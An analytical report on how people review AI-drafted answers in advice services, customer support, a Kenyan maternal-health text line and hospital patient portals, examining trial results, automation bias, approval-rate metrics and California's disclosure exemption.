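The adviser types a question into the office's usual chat program. The software searches only approved sources, which in the pilot were the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance site for advisers. A language model writes an answer from the passages found and adds links to them. In March 2025 the model was Anthropic's Claude, according to *Building Caddy*, a question-and-answer session with Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice hosted by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations.

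The draft then goes to a supervisor, who has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a box for edits. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with anything the supervisor added. If not, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The adviser then gives the client the answer in their own words.

The adviser is therefore the operator and the supervisor is the reviewer. Separating the two roles means the adviser never sees a rejected draft and so cannot be misled by it. In most drafting systems, the person who has to reply reads the draft first, which exposes them to automation bias.

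The supervisor can open the links and knows the subject, but has not heard the client. Suppose an adviser asks whether someone can claim a certain benefit and forgets to mention that the person moved to the UK last year. The draft may summarise the guidance correctly, and the supervisor may be right to approve it for the question asked, but it could still be wrong for the client. Nobody checks what the adviser then tells the client. Callers may not know that AI is involved. Baker (2025), in *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half*, quotes Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, as saying that people "won't know" that the person helping them is using it.

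Approval also has a regulatory purpose. Offices need accreditation to give immigration advice, and Pearson told SCVO that Caddy is compatible with this requirement because it does not advise anyone directly. A supervisor working under the office's accreditation validates each answer.

### What the randomised trial measured

The pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices. i.AI describes the test as a randomised controlled trial, with a control group of advisers who did not have Caddy. The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. i.AI's public summaries do not include the number of advisers, the size of either group or any margin of error.

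| Outcome | Result | Who or what supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts good enough to pass on without revision | 80% | Supervisors' decisions |
| Time to draft, check and return an answer | About 4 minutes | Timing |
| Adviser confident in the advice given | About twice as likely as in the control group | Advisers' own reports |
| Client's issue resolved | About 1.5 times as likely as in the control group | Advisers' own reports |

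The last row needs some care because two accounts of the result differ. i.AI states on its project page, *Caddy*, that advisers with the tool were 1.5 times more likely to resolve client issues. In UKAuthority's fuller account, they were more likely to *say* they could resolve them. An adviser who has just received a supervisor-approved answer has good reason to feel confident and consider the matter settled, even if the answer is wrong. A stronger test would have been to ask the clients some weeks later whether they had received the benefit or kept the flat.

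The accounts also disagree about how much time Caddy saved. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, while Baker reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. The two measures differ because a call also includes the client explaining the problem. Either reduction would be a large saving for the adviser and the client. But the four minutes is how long the adviser waits. An organisation short of supervisors would most want to know how long the supervisor works, which neither figure measures.

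*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) reports that people in the control groups for some of the team's trials borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool. If that happened with Caddy, the real benefits could be larger than the reported ones.

### What the other 20 percent implies for supervisors

Stanford Justice Innovation treats the 80 percent approval rate as an accuracy rate, meaning that Caddy was right eight times out of ten. That does not follow, because a supervisor may rewrite a correct draft that is unclear, or approve one that is wrong. If p is again the error rate and d the detection rate, and r is the share of correct drafts that the supervisor edits or rejects anyway, then

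share edited or rejected = pd + (1 − p)r.

The trial gives only the total, 20 percent. Very different situations can produce it, as these hypothetical figures show.

| Drafts that are wrong (p) | Wrong drafts caught (d) | Correct drafts revised anyway (r) | Total edited or rejected | Wrong answers approved per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | about 16% | 20% | 5 |
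| 30% | 50% | about 7% | 20% | 150 |

The bottom row is pessimistic, but the published figures do not rule it out.

The missing 20 percent arose partly because two websites did not always cover specialised welfare or debt problems, and partly because vague questions led to poor answers. An experienced supervisor will probably notice when an answer is thin or beside the point, but is less likely to catch one that gets an income limit slightly wrong and has a working link to the right paragraph. The rejected drafts may therefore include a larger share of the obvious failures than of the subtle ones.

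For every 1,000 questions, the supervisors approve about 800 drafts unchanged and have to deal with the other 200. Those 200 are probably for the harder questions, which would also have taken longest under the old system, so supervisors are unlikely to save close to 80 percent of their time. The 800 also take time if supervisors check each one against its source, and they are tempted to skim after a long run of good drafts.

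The trial's published results don't include the number of errors that supervisors let through. This omission is easy to miss because of how such tools are usually evaluated. i.AI suggests that an operator use the tool and a supervisor check the output, as senior staff normally would. But if the supervisor's approval is also the measure of quality, every approved answer counts as correct and the supervisor's detection rate is 100 percent by definition. To measure the actual rate, a specialist would have to re-examine a random sample of approved answers. The pilot was big enough for this. If a specialist checked 300 approved answers and found no errors, the offices could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent were wrong.

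### How Caddy has changed since the pilot

By September 2026 more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 more were on a waiting list, according to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*. i.AI hopes to reach all 250 offices. The roll-out has been slower than Citizens Advice expected in March 2025, when it was planning to go national that year. Advisers give the tool a 90 percent approval rating, which measures how much they like it and is not comparable with the supervisors' 80 percent.

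The rule about checking may also have loosened. In March 2025 Citizens Advice stated the principle that a supervisor must review every AI-generated response. i.AI now describes Caddy as a tool that "routes responses for human checks when needed", without explaining who or what decides when they are needed.

Citizens Advice had been considering such a change for some time. During the pilot, some advisers complained about waiting for approval in low-risk cases, and the team began to look at letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's approval, and perhaps later a chatbot for clients with basic questions. When someone asked Pearson whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step, he called the role a crucial safeguard but said Citizens Advice planned to automate responses that were consistently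 correct.

A bank of vetted answers makes sense if many callers ask the same thing, because a specialist can spend an hour on an answer that advisers will use a thousand times. But the offices would need to check every answer again before adding it. Otherwise the bank would include any errors that supervisors missed when they approved the original drafts, and advisers would repeat those errors to many callers. Benefit rates and rules also change, so a correct answer may be wrong a month later.

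### Suggested replies for customer-support agents

An adviser who approves their own answers works much like an agent in a commercial call centre. The best-known study of that arrangement, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers a large, unnamed American company that sells business software to small firms. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat in sessions that average about 40 minutes.

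The tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A supplier had trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. As the customer typed, the agent saw links to the company's technical documents and suggested replies, which the agent could copy, change or ignore. The tool offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data, and in normal operation 30 to 40 percent of chats had no suggestions.

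The company introduced the tool in stages, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first had to take a three-hour online course taught by only two people. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that the team could keep working. The average share of a team's active agents who had the tool rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent by January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare the change in agents' performance after they got the tool with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. They allowed for each agent's usual performance and length of service. The data covered about 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool.

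Managers might have given the tool to their strongest agents first, which would have exaggerated its benefits. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when each agent's team first got the tool. The estimated gain was larger than in the original analysis.

With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more chats per hour, up from just under two. The average hides big differences:

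- The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more per hour.
- Agents with less than a month's service gained about 0.7 resolved chats per hour, while those with more than a year's service gained nothing measurable.
- Agents who had the tool from the start did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.
- The most skilled fifth got no faster overall, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

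The likely reason is that the tool passes on the habits of the best agents, who have nothing to learn from it.

Agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average, either copying them or retyping them in similar words. Agents with more than a year's service started at about 30 percent and those with under three months at 37 percent, but the gap closed within five months. The most skilled agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though it did not improve their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them were relying on the tool too much, because accepting an adequate suggestion takes less effort than writing a better answer.

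### Why faster resolution does not establish accuracy

The company recorded how long chats took, how many resolved the customer's problem, and how satisfied customers were. Nobody compared what the agents said with the correct answer, so the study does not measure how often the suggestions were wrong or how often agents caught the errors.

How much this matters depends on the question. If an agent suggests the wrong fix for a login problem, the customer still cannot log in and will say so, which makes resolution a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. But a small-business owner who gets the wrong rule about payroll tax may thank the agent, give a high rating and discover the mistake months later. Payroll and taxes was one of the two most common topics, which together made up half of all chats. Advice about benefits or debt is usually more like the payroll example.

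Repeat contacts are a somewhat better sign of a bad answer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, measured how many customers came back. With AI, the weakest fifth of agents responded about 12 percent faster, and their customers were no more likely to come back. The strongest fifth became about 9 percent slower, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. The share who came back between ten minutes and three days later did not clearly change for any group. The experiment supports the American finding that AI suggestions can make the best agents worse, but repeat contacts do not reveal errors that customers do not notice.

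The American company is anonymous, so no public record shows whether it still uses the tool. GPT-3 is out of date, and a current model would make fewer factual mistakes. The slight decline among the best agents might disappear if the suggestions became better than their own answers.

### A supervisor who approves and an agent who decides alone

| | Caddy, as piloted | Suggested replies in support chats |
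|---|---|---|
| Who sees the draft first | A supervisor | The agent talking to the customer |
| What they can check it against | Linked guidance and their own experience | Technical documents and their own experience |
| What they know about the case | The question the adviser typed | The whole conversation |
| Time pressure | An adviser and a client are waiting | The customer is waiting, sometimes along with others |
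| Measured results | Approval, waiting time, advisers' reports | Speed, resolution, customer satisfaction |

The agent's one advantage over the supervisor is being able to check a doubtful suggestion by asking the customer another question or having them try the fix. But new agents, who gain most from suggestions, are also the least able to tell when one is wrong. Caddy avoids this problem by having an expert approve the draft before the novice receives the answer. This takes up the expert's time, which the offices already lacked.

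An experiment with caseworkers in the United States gives some idea of how a wrong suggestion affects a person deciding alone. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, made a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit programmes from vetted documents and cites its sources. In a randomised trial, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, modelled on real ones, to which the researchers knew the right answers. The chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent, and by most on the hardest questions, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. But when its suggestion was wrong, accuracy on the easy questions was two thirds lower than among caseworkers who saw no suggestion, which means that many gave up an answer they would have got right. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less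 over time.

That trial had no supervisor, so it cannot show how many of those wrong answers a second person would have caught. But it suggests that Caddy protects advisers from a real danger by having a supervisor review answers first. Letting advisers approve their own answers would remove that protection, though perhaps with little added risk if only the most experienced do it.

The Department for Education tried a version in which the expert operates the tool. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, by the digital agency dxw, describes the three-month experiment. Regional officers send policy questions to a central team of specialists, who used an assistant to find the relevant guidance before replying. The assistant helped when the answer was somewhere in a long set of documents on one subject, but not when the question needed judgement or local knowledge.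 dxw concluded that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. The specialists reading the drafts can do that, and nobody else has to wait for an approval. This arrangement works only where specialists were already answering the questions themselves.

Reviewers can also do better when they already know what the text should contain. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, had a model write the letters that confirm what an adviser and client discussed. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that advisers in two pilots generated more than 500 letters. Over 45 percent were ready to send as they were, and another 47 percent needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. The adviser had taken part in the conversation and could notice if the letter left out a deadline, whereas Caddy's supervisors could not notice if something the client had said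 was missing. These figures are judgements by the people who edited the letters, and do not include a count of mistakes in the letters clients received.

### PROMPTS, a text-message help desk in Kenya

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health. It sends reminders and health information, and women can text back questions. *PROMPTS* (2024), by the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a help desk that sometimes handled 5,000 or more questions a day. Software trained on 190,000 labelled questions sorted them into more than 200 categories and suggested replies, with a stated accuracy of 85 percent. Nurses, clinical officers and other agents reviewed every suggested reply before it went out. If a message mentioned a danger sign such as heavy bleeding, the software moved it to the front of the queue and an agent usually phoned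 the woman.

At 85 percent accuracy, about 750 of every 5,000 suggestions would have been wrong in some way. Jacaranda's published figures do not include the number of these that agents corrected.

Hamilton, in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, reports that by 2025 the AI was answering on its own about 70 percent of the 10,000 to 12,000 questions that came in each day. The other 30 percent, which were urgent or complicated, went to about a dozen agents who were trained nurses. According to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, Jacaranda had also moved to its own language model, UlizaMama, which writes personalised replies in English and Swahili.

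Jacaranda may not have gone from checking everything to checking less than a third. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a randomised trial published in 2025, describes a help desk that sent automated guidance in roughly 86 percent of cases and passed the rest to clinical agents. If that was the practice during the trial, Gavi's account may describe a stricter procedure than agents followed, or the arrangements may have changed more than once.

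A dozen people could not review everything. If each of them worked one eight-hour shift a day, they would have about half a minute for each of the 10,000 to 12,000 daily replies. Reviewing only the 30 percent gives them nearly two minutes each, which is still not much time to check a reply to a woman describing symptoms late in pregnancy.

With this arrangement, safety depends mainly on how well the software sorts the questions. Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that the software identifies a question's type and urgency with 90 to 93 percent accuracy. At 10,000 questions a day, that means 700 to 1,000 sorting errors. Many will be harmless, such as sending a routine question to a nurse. The dangerous error is treating an urgent question as routine, because the woman gets an automated reply and no nurse sees her question. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors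 are of each kind.

Of the deployments described here, only PROMPTS has evidence about the people it serves. Enrolled women were 20 percent more likely to attend at least four prenatal visits and 18 percent more likely to have two or more check-ups after the birth. These results are for the whole service, including the scheduled reminders, so they cannot show whether the replies to women's questions were accurate or whether the nurses' review made those replies safer.

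## Draft replies to patients' messages

Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical records. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of these messages rose by 157 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes a day per clinician, with more than a third of that time outside working hours. Hospitals have therefore tried having a model draft replies for clinicians to review, an arrangement much like the Kenyan help desk's.

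### From the patient's message to the reply

Most of the live tests used a drafting tool inside Epic, a widely used electronic health record. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked at Stanford in 2023. When a message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, classified it as a general question or one about results, medications or paperwork. The software combined the prompt for that category with the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit, and GPT-4 wrote a draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank page.

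The clinician both operates the model and reviews its draft, and can check the draft against the patient's chart. The model receives only part of that chart, so a draft can agree with everything in the prompt and still be wrong for the patient, for instance because the relevant test result is in an older note that the prompt left out.

### How often clinicians start from the draft

Four hospital systems have published detailed results from live use.

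| Place and date | Participants | Replies started from a draft | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | 162 clinicians | 20% (average per clinician) | No reliable change |
| San Diego, summer 2023 | 122 physicians, 52 of them with the tool | Not reported | Reading took 22% longer, writing about the same |
| New York University, October 2023–August 2024 | 75 health professionals | 19% | Median of 331 seconds from a draft, 355 from scratch |
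| Groningen, Netherlands, March–June 2024 | 100 clinicians | 58% | Median of 153 seconds when they kept some of the draft, 157 from a blank page |

The Stanford average gives every clinician equal weight, regardless of how many replies they sent. Together, clinicians used only about 14 percent of the drafts available to them when they replied. Primary-care pharmacists used 44 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for primary-care doctors and advanced practitioners.

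The Stanford clinicians took just over four minutes on average to reply both before and during the pilot, but they reported less strain. Their mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion score from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and there was no control group. A draft may make a reply easier to start, even for someone who then writes their own, but people who are hopeful about a new tool may also report feeling better. These results cannot separate the two effects.

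The San Diego test did have controls. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 25 of 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately and the other 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments worked without drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 22 percent and reply length by 18 percent. Writing time fell by 6 percent, which could be chance. Reading time ran from opening the message to clicking a reply button, so it included time spent on drafts that the physician then rejected. The first group's median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31.

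The Groningen clinicians seemed much keener to use the drafts, but they often deleted nearly all of the text. They started 529 of their 919 replies from a draft, but only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept a word match of at least 10 percent with it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians clicked the wrong button. When clinicians kept more of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to start writing instead of 34, which cancelled most of the gain. Draft use ranged from 21 percent of replies in oncology to 100 percent in orthopaedics, although every specialty had the same prompts.

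Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from New York in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, which covers more than 55,000 messages, reports a 7 percent gain in speed when clinicians used drafts. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so some of the gain may reflect easier messages. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply.

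Suppose 100 messages arrive, each with a draft reply. Clinicians answer 20 and start four of those replies from the draft. At 24 seconds each, those four drafts save 96 seconds. If clinicians spend one second glancing at each of the other 96 drafts, they lose the entire saving. Mandal's team therefore suggests drafting only for messages where a draft is likely to help. Better prompts raised use of the drafts from 12 to 20 percent during the study.

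Other hospitals have had similar results. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians at one hospital used 12 percent of drafts. Clinicians at another used 17.5 percent, and sent only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies and reports low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings.

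### What clinicians change

Tai-Seale and colleagues print some of the San Diego drafts beside the replies physicians sent. In one example, a patient's knee pain had improved on its own, but an elbow hurt. The draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray would probably show little unless there had been an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

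Another draft included an offer of a new prescription for a dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician removed the offer and asked whether the patient was comfortable with such a high dose and its side effects. Whether such an offer is true depends on whether the doctor who sends it then writes the prescription, so reviewers have to check what a draft commits them to do as well as what it says about the patient.

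In Groningen, a draft advised a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A reader without medical training would have had no reason to question either number.

Many edits have little to do with errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Editing with AI* that a central part of doctors' editing was adapting generic answers to local practices, terms and expectations. Doctors also made the text shorter and more conversational. The amount of editing is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as the supervisors' approval rate was for Caddy.

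### Newer models that see more of the chart

The Stanford, San Diego and Groningen tests all used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now obsolete. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) uses Mayo Clinic messages from early 2026 to compare Epic's drafts with those of two systems that the hospital runs itself. In these two systems, one model searches the hospital's records and a radiation-treatment database for relevant information, then GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the reply.

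Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written each draft. They judged that about 28 percent of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70 percent of those from the hospital's own systems. Average quality was 2.95 out of 5 for Epic's drafts, and 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini for the hospital's.

The hospital's systems differed from Epic's in both their models and their access to patients' records, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Access to the records probably mattered, because the gap was especially wide for completeness. Epic's drafts also became less complete as messages got harder, while the completeness of drafts from the hospital's systems hardly changed.

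The researchers left out messages that depended on earlier correspondence, images or live hospital systems, which favoured all the systems tested. The clinicians estimated how much editing each draft would need but didn't edit it. They agreed only weakly about which drafts were correct, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some drafts rated as needing no editing may therefore contain errors that the rater missed. Cao and colleagues warn that a clinician may still have to verify a draft that needs no changes, so less editing doesn't necessarily mean less work.

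### How edit-F1 counts additions and deletions

Asking clinicians to rate drafts is slow. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, developed an automatic estimate at Dartmouth. They started with 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at one American hospital system from 2020 to 2024. They set aside 144,000 for training models and drew their tests from the rest:

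- 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians had sent at the time
- 300 real messages with new replies by four paid nurses, who had plenty of time and a list of themes to cover
- 100 partly synthetic messages, with replies written in the same way, which the researchers could release to the public

In the study covered by Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, researchers compared language models' draft replies with replies that clinicians had written without them. The hospital did not use these models for live messages, although the press release describes a portal that already uses AI to draft replies.

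The method splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each one, a judge model looks in the draft for content that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If there is some, the sentence counts as an expected match, and if not, as an expected addition. The method then removes the matching content from the draft and counts every remaining sentence as an expected deletion. With M matches, A additions and D deletions:

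precision = M / (M + D)

recall = M / (M + A)

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Precision is the share of the draft worth keeping, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Edit-F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to act as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators 96 percent of the time.

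One of Dartmouth's examples concerns a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly sick. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The full replies below are hypothetical, but the two matching pairs resemble ones in the paper.

| Clinician's reply | AI draft | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
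| I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms. | I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous. | 1 match |
| Have you eaten anything out of the ordinary? | Have you recently changed your diet? | 1 match |
| Is there any chance you could be pregnant? | (nothing) | 1 addition |
| Please call us if you start vomiting. | (nothing) | 1 addition |
| (nothing) | Five sentences about reflux drugs and what to eat | 5 deletions |

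Precision is 2/7 (about 0.29), recall is 2/4 (0.5), and edit-F1 is 4/11 (about 0.36). The pregnancy question and the expression of sympathy have equal weight, so a draft that included the question but left out the sympathy would get the same score, although it would be much more useful.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing that a draft saves, so 0.26 would mean 26 percent fewer edits, but the formula measures that saving against an equally long draft that contains nothing usable. In the example, such a draft would take 11 edits (seven deletions and four additions), and the actual draft takes seven edits, which is 36 percent fewer. A clinician starting from a blank page would only have to write four sentences.

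A draft saves effort only when reading and deleting its unwanted sentences takes less effort than writing the useful ones would have. The highest-scoring model had a precision of 0.20, so a clinician would delete four sentences for each one kept. Its drafts would save effort only if reading and deleting a sentence took less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. That is plausible for a fast reader, but it leaves little margin, and in the live tests the extra reading used up most of the time saved on writing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that physicians would need to be editing less than 30 percent of a draft for it to help substantially.

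### What the Dartmouth models scored

Three of the six models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Aloe, a version of Llama 3 adapted for healthcare. A hospital can run such models on its own servers, so patients' data doesn't have to leave the hospital. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) only on the 100 partly synthetic messages. All six models are now old. These are the results on those 100 messages.

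| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local models, basic prompt (average) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Small local models after TADPOLE training (average) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS, prompt with themes | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply (40 messages) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

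The eight themes are things a reply may contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, or a plan in case the patient gets worse. TADPOLE trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies built around these themes. The best small model trained this way, a version of Qwen3, scored 0.25, almost the same as Gemini. On the 300 messages that nurses had answered with plenty of time, the small models did worse, averaging 0.10 with a basic prompt and 0.14 after TADPOLE training.

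A second version of the score measures only whether the draft and the reply cover the same themes. It showed that the small models tended to explain and advise where clinicians asked questions. Across all three test sets, 36 percent of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2 percent of drafts from the small models with a basic prompt. A medical assessment appeared in 89 percent of those drafts and 34 percent of clinicians' replies. TADPOLE training brought both figures close to the clinicians'.

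A missing question is harder to notice when the draft gives plausible advice in its place. In the nausea case, the physician had to think of pregnancy without any prompting from the draft.

### Why one clinician's reply is a poor guide to another's

Seegmiller and colleagues measured how much clinicians differ by collecting three replies to each of 40 messages and scoring one clinician's reply as a draft for another's. The average score was 0.24, so a model that wrote exactly like a competent colleague would score about the same, as the best models already do.

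A low score may mean that the draft is bad, or that the message had several good answers and the model gave a different one, because the method penalises a sound alternative as much as an error. A score similar to a colleague's does not show that a draft is safe either, since the draft could still be missing one important sentence.

Although the totals were similar, Gemini's drafts contained 43 percent of what the clinician wanted to write, compared with 25 percent for a colleague's reply. More of Gemini's text was also surplus, so shortening the drafts might be the easiest improvement, provided the model cuts only the surplus.

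Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting models to individual clinicians. Some clinicians, for example, tell patients what to do if they get worse, while others think this advice is more of a burden than a help. An adapted model would probably reduce editing, but it would also learn to leave out whatever the clinician usually leaves out, and the clinician is least likely to notice those omissions when reviewing the draft.

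### When the reply follows the draft

Doctors' habits also differed widely in a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 100 messages from imaginary cancer patients and to draft replies to them. An oncologist checked the patients' messages for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages unaided and then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

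The content of the edited replies was much closer to the drafts than to what doctors wrote unaided. Agreement between doctors on clinical content rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. Some convergence is inevitable when two people edit the same text, and the extra information may have helped patients. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. Chen, Guevara and colleagues conclude that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the case along with its wording, which suggests automation bias.

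Doctors judged that sending GPT-4's draft unedited risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1 percent) and death in one. Two doctors rated 56 of the drafts, and one rated the other 44. Most of the danger came from drafts that misjudged the urgency of the situation or failed to convey it. According to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, the doctors considered the drafts safe in 82.1 percent of cases and fit to send without editing in 58.3 percent. The article doesn't give the risk for edited replies, so it cannot show how much of the danger the doctors removed. A current model would probably produce fewer dangerous drafts than GPT-4 did.

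In a 2025 experiment on how often physicians catch errors in drafted replies, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages with drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 missed each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one of the 20 sent no errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

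The physicians were working on test messages, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert. But clinicians in live use discard most drafts, which removes any errors in them even if nobody notices them.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 1,570 live Stanford drafts from late 2024 and early 2025. It flagged 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 that they did not, so clinicians were evidently rejecting the worse drafts.

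The rejected drafts more often had conspicuous faults, such as an incomplete answer or another patient's data. Subtle errors, such as failing to recommend more urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the flagged errors in the drafts that clinicians used. This would be expected if reviewers notice visible errors and miss omissions, but the evidence is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 flagged errors, so a difference of about one percentage point may come down to one or two of them.

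The checker was unreliable, because fewer than half of the specific errors it reported matched those a physician found. The physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, but the researchers had chosen a large share of those 100 because the checker had flagged them. The checker examined drafts, not the replies that clinicians sent, so some of the 36 errors may never have reached a patient.

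### California's exemption for messages a clinician has read

Patients often cannot tell that a model drafted a reply. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires healthcare providers to tell them in some cases. The law covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. The message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. Emails must display the notice prominently at the beginning, and online chats must display it throughout, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024). The law does not cover messages about scheduling and billing.

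Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) noted in August that legislators had added this exemption while the bill was under discussion. Every live deployment described above could qualify if the clinician actually reads the draft.

The exemption gives hospitals a reason to have a clinician review the model's replies before they reach patients. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* counts this incentive among the law's benefits. The incentive may be small, though. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,455 people preferred AI-drafted replies to doctors' own, whether or not they knew about the AI, and disclosure lowered their satisfaction only slightly.

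But a quick skim exempts a reply from the AI notice just as a careful check does, because the law's phrase "read and reviewed" sets no minimum time and does not require the clinician to open the chart. Careful review has saved clinicians little or no time in live tests, so a hospital that wants both faster replies and no AI notice has an incentive to let its clinicians skim.

The exemption also means that patients get no notice when their clinician has missed an error. A patient who knew that a model had drafted the reply might question advice that did not fit their case. However, patients might soon ignore a notice that appeared on every message, and a doctor who sends a reply is responsible for it however it was written.

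San Diego chose to disclose its use of software before the law existed. By default, its messages ended with a line stating that software had generated part of the text and that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. In the elbow example, the draft included that line before the physician had made any edits.

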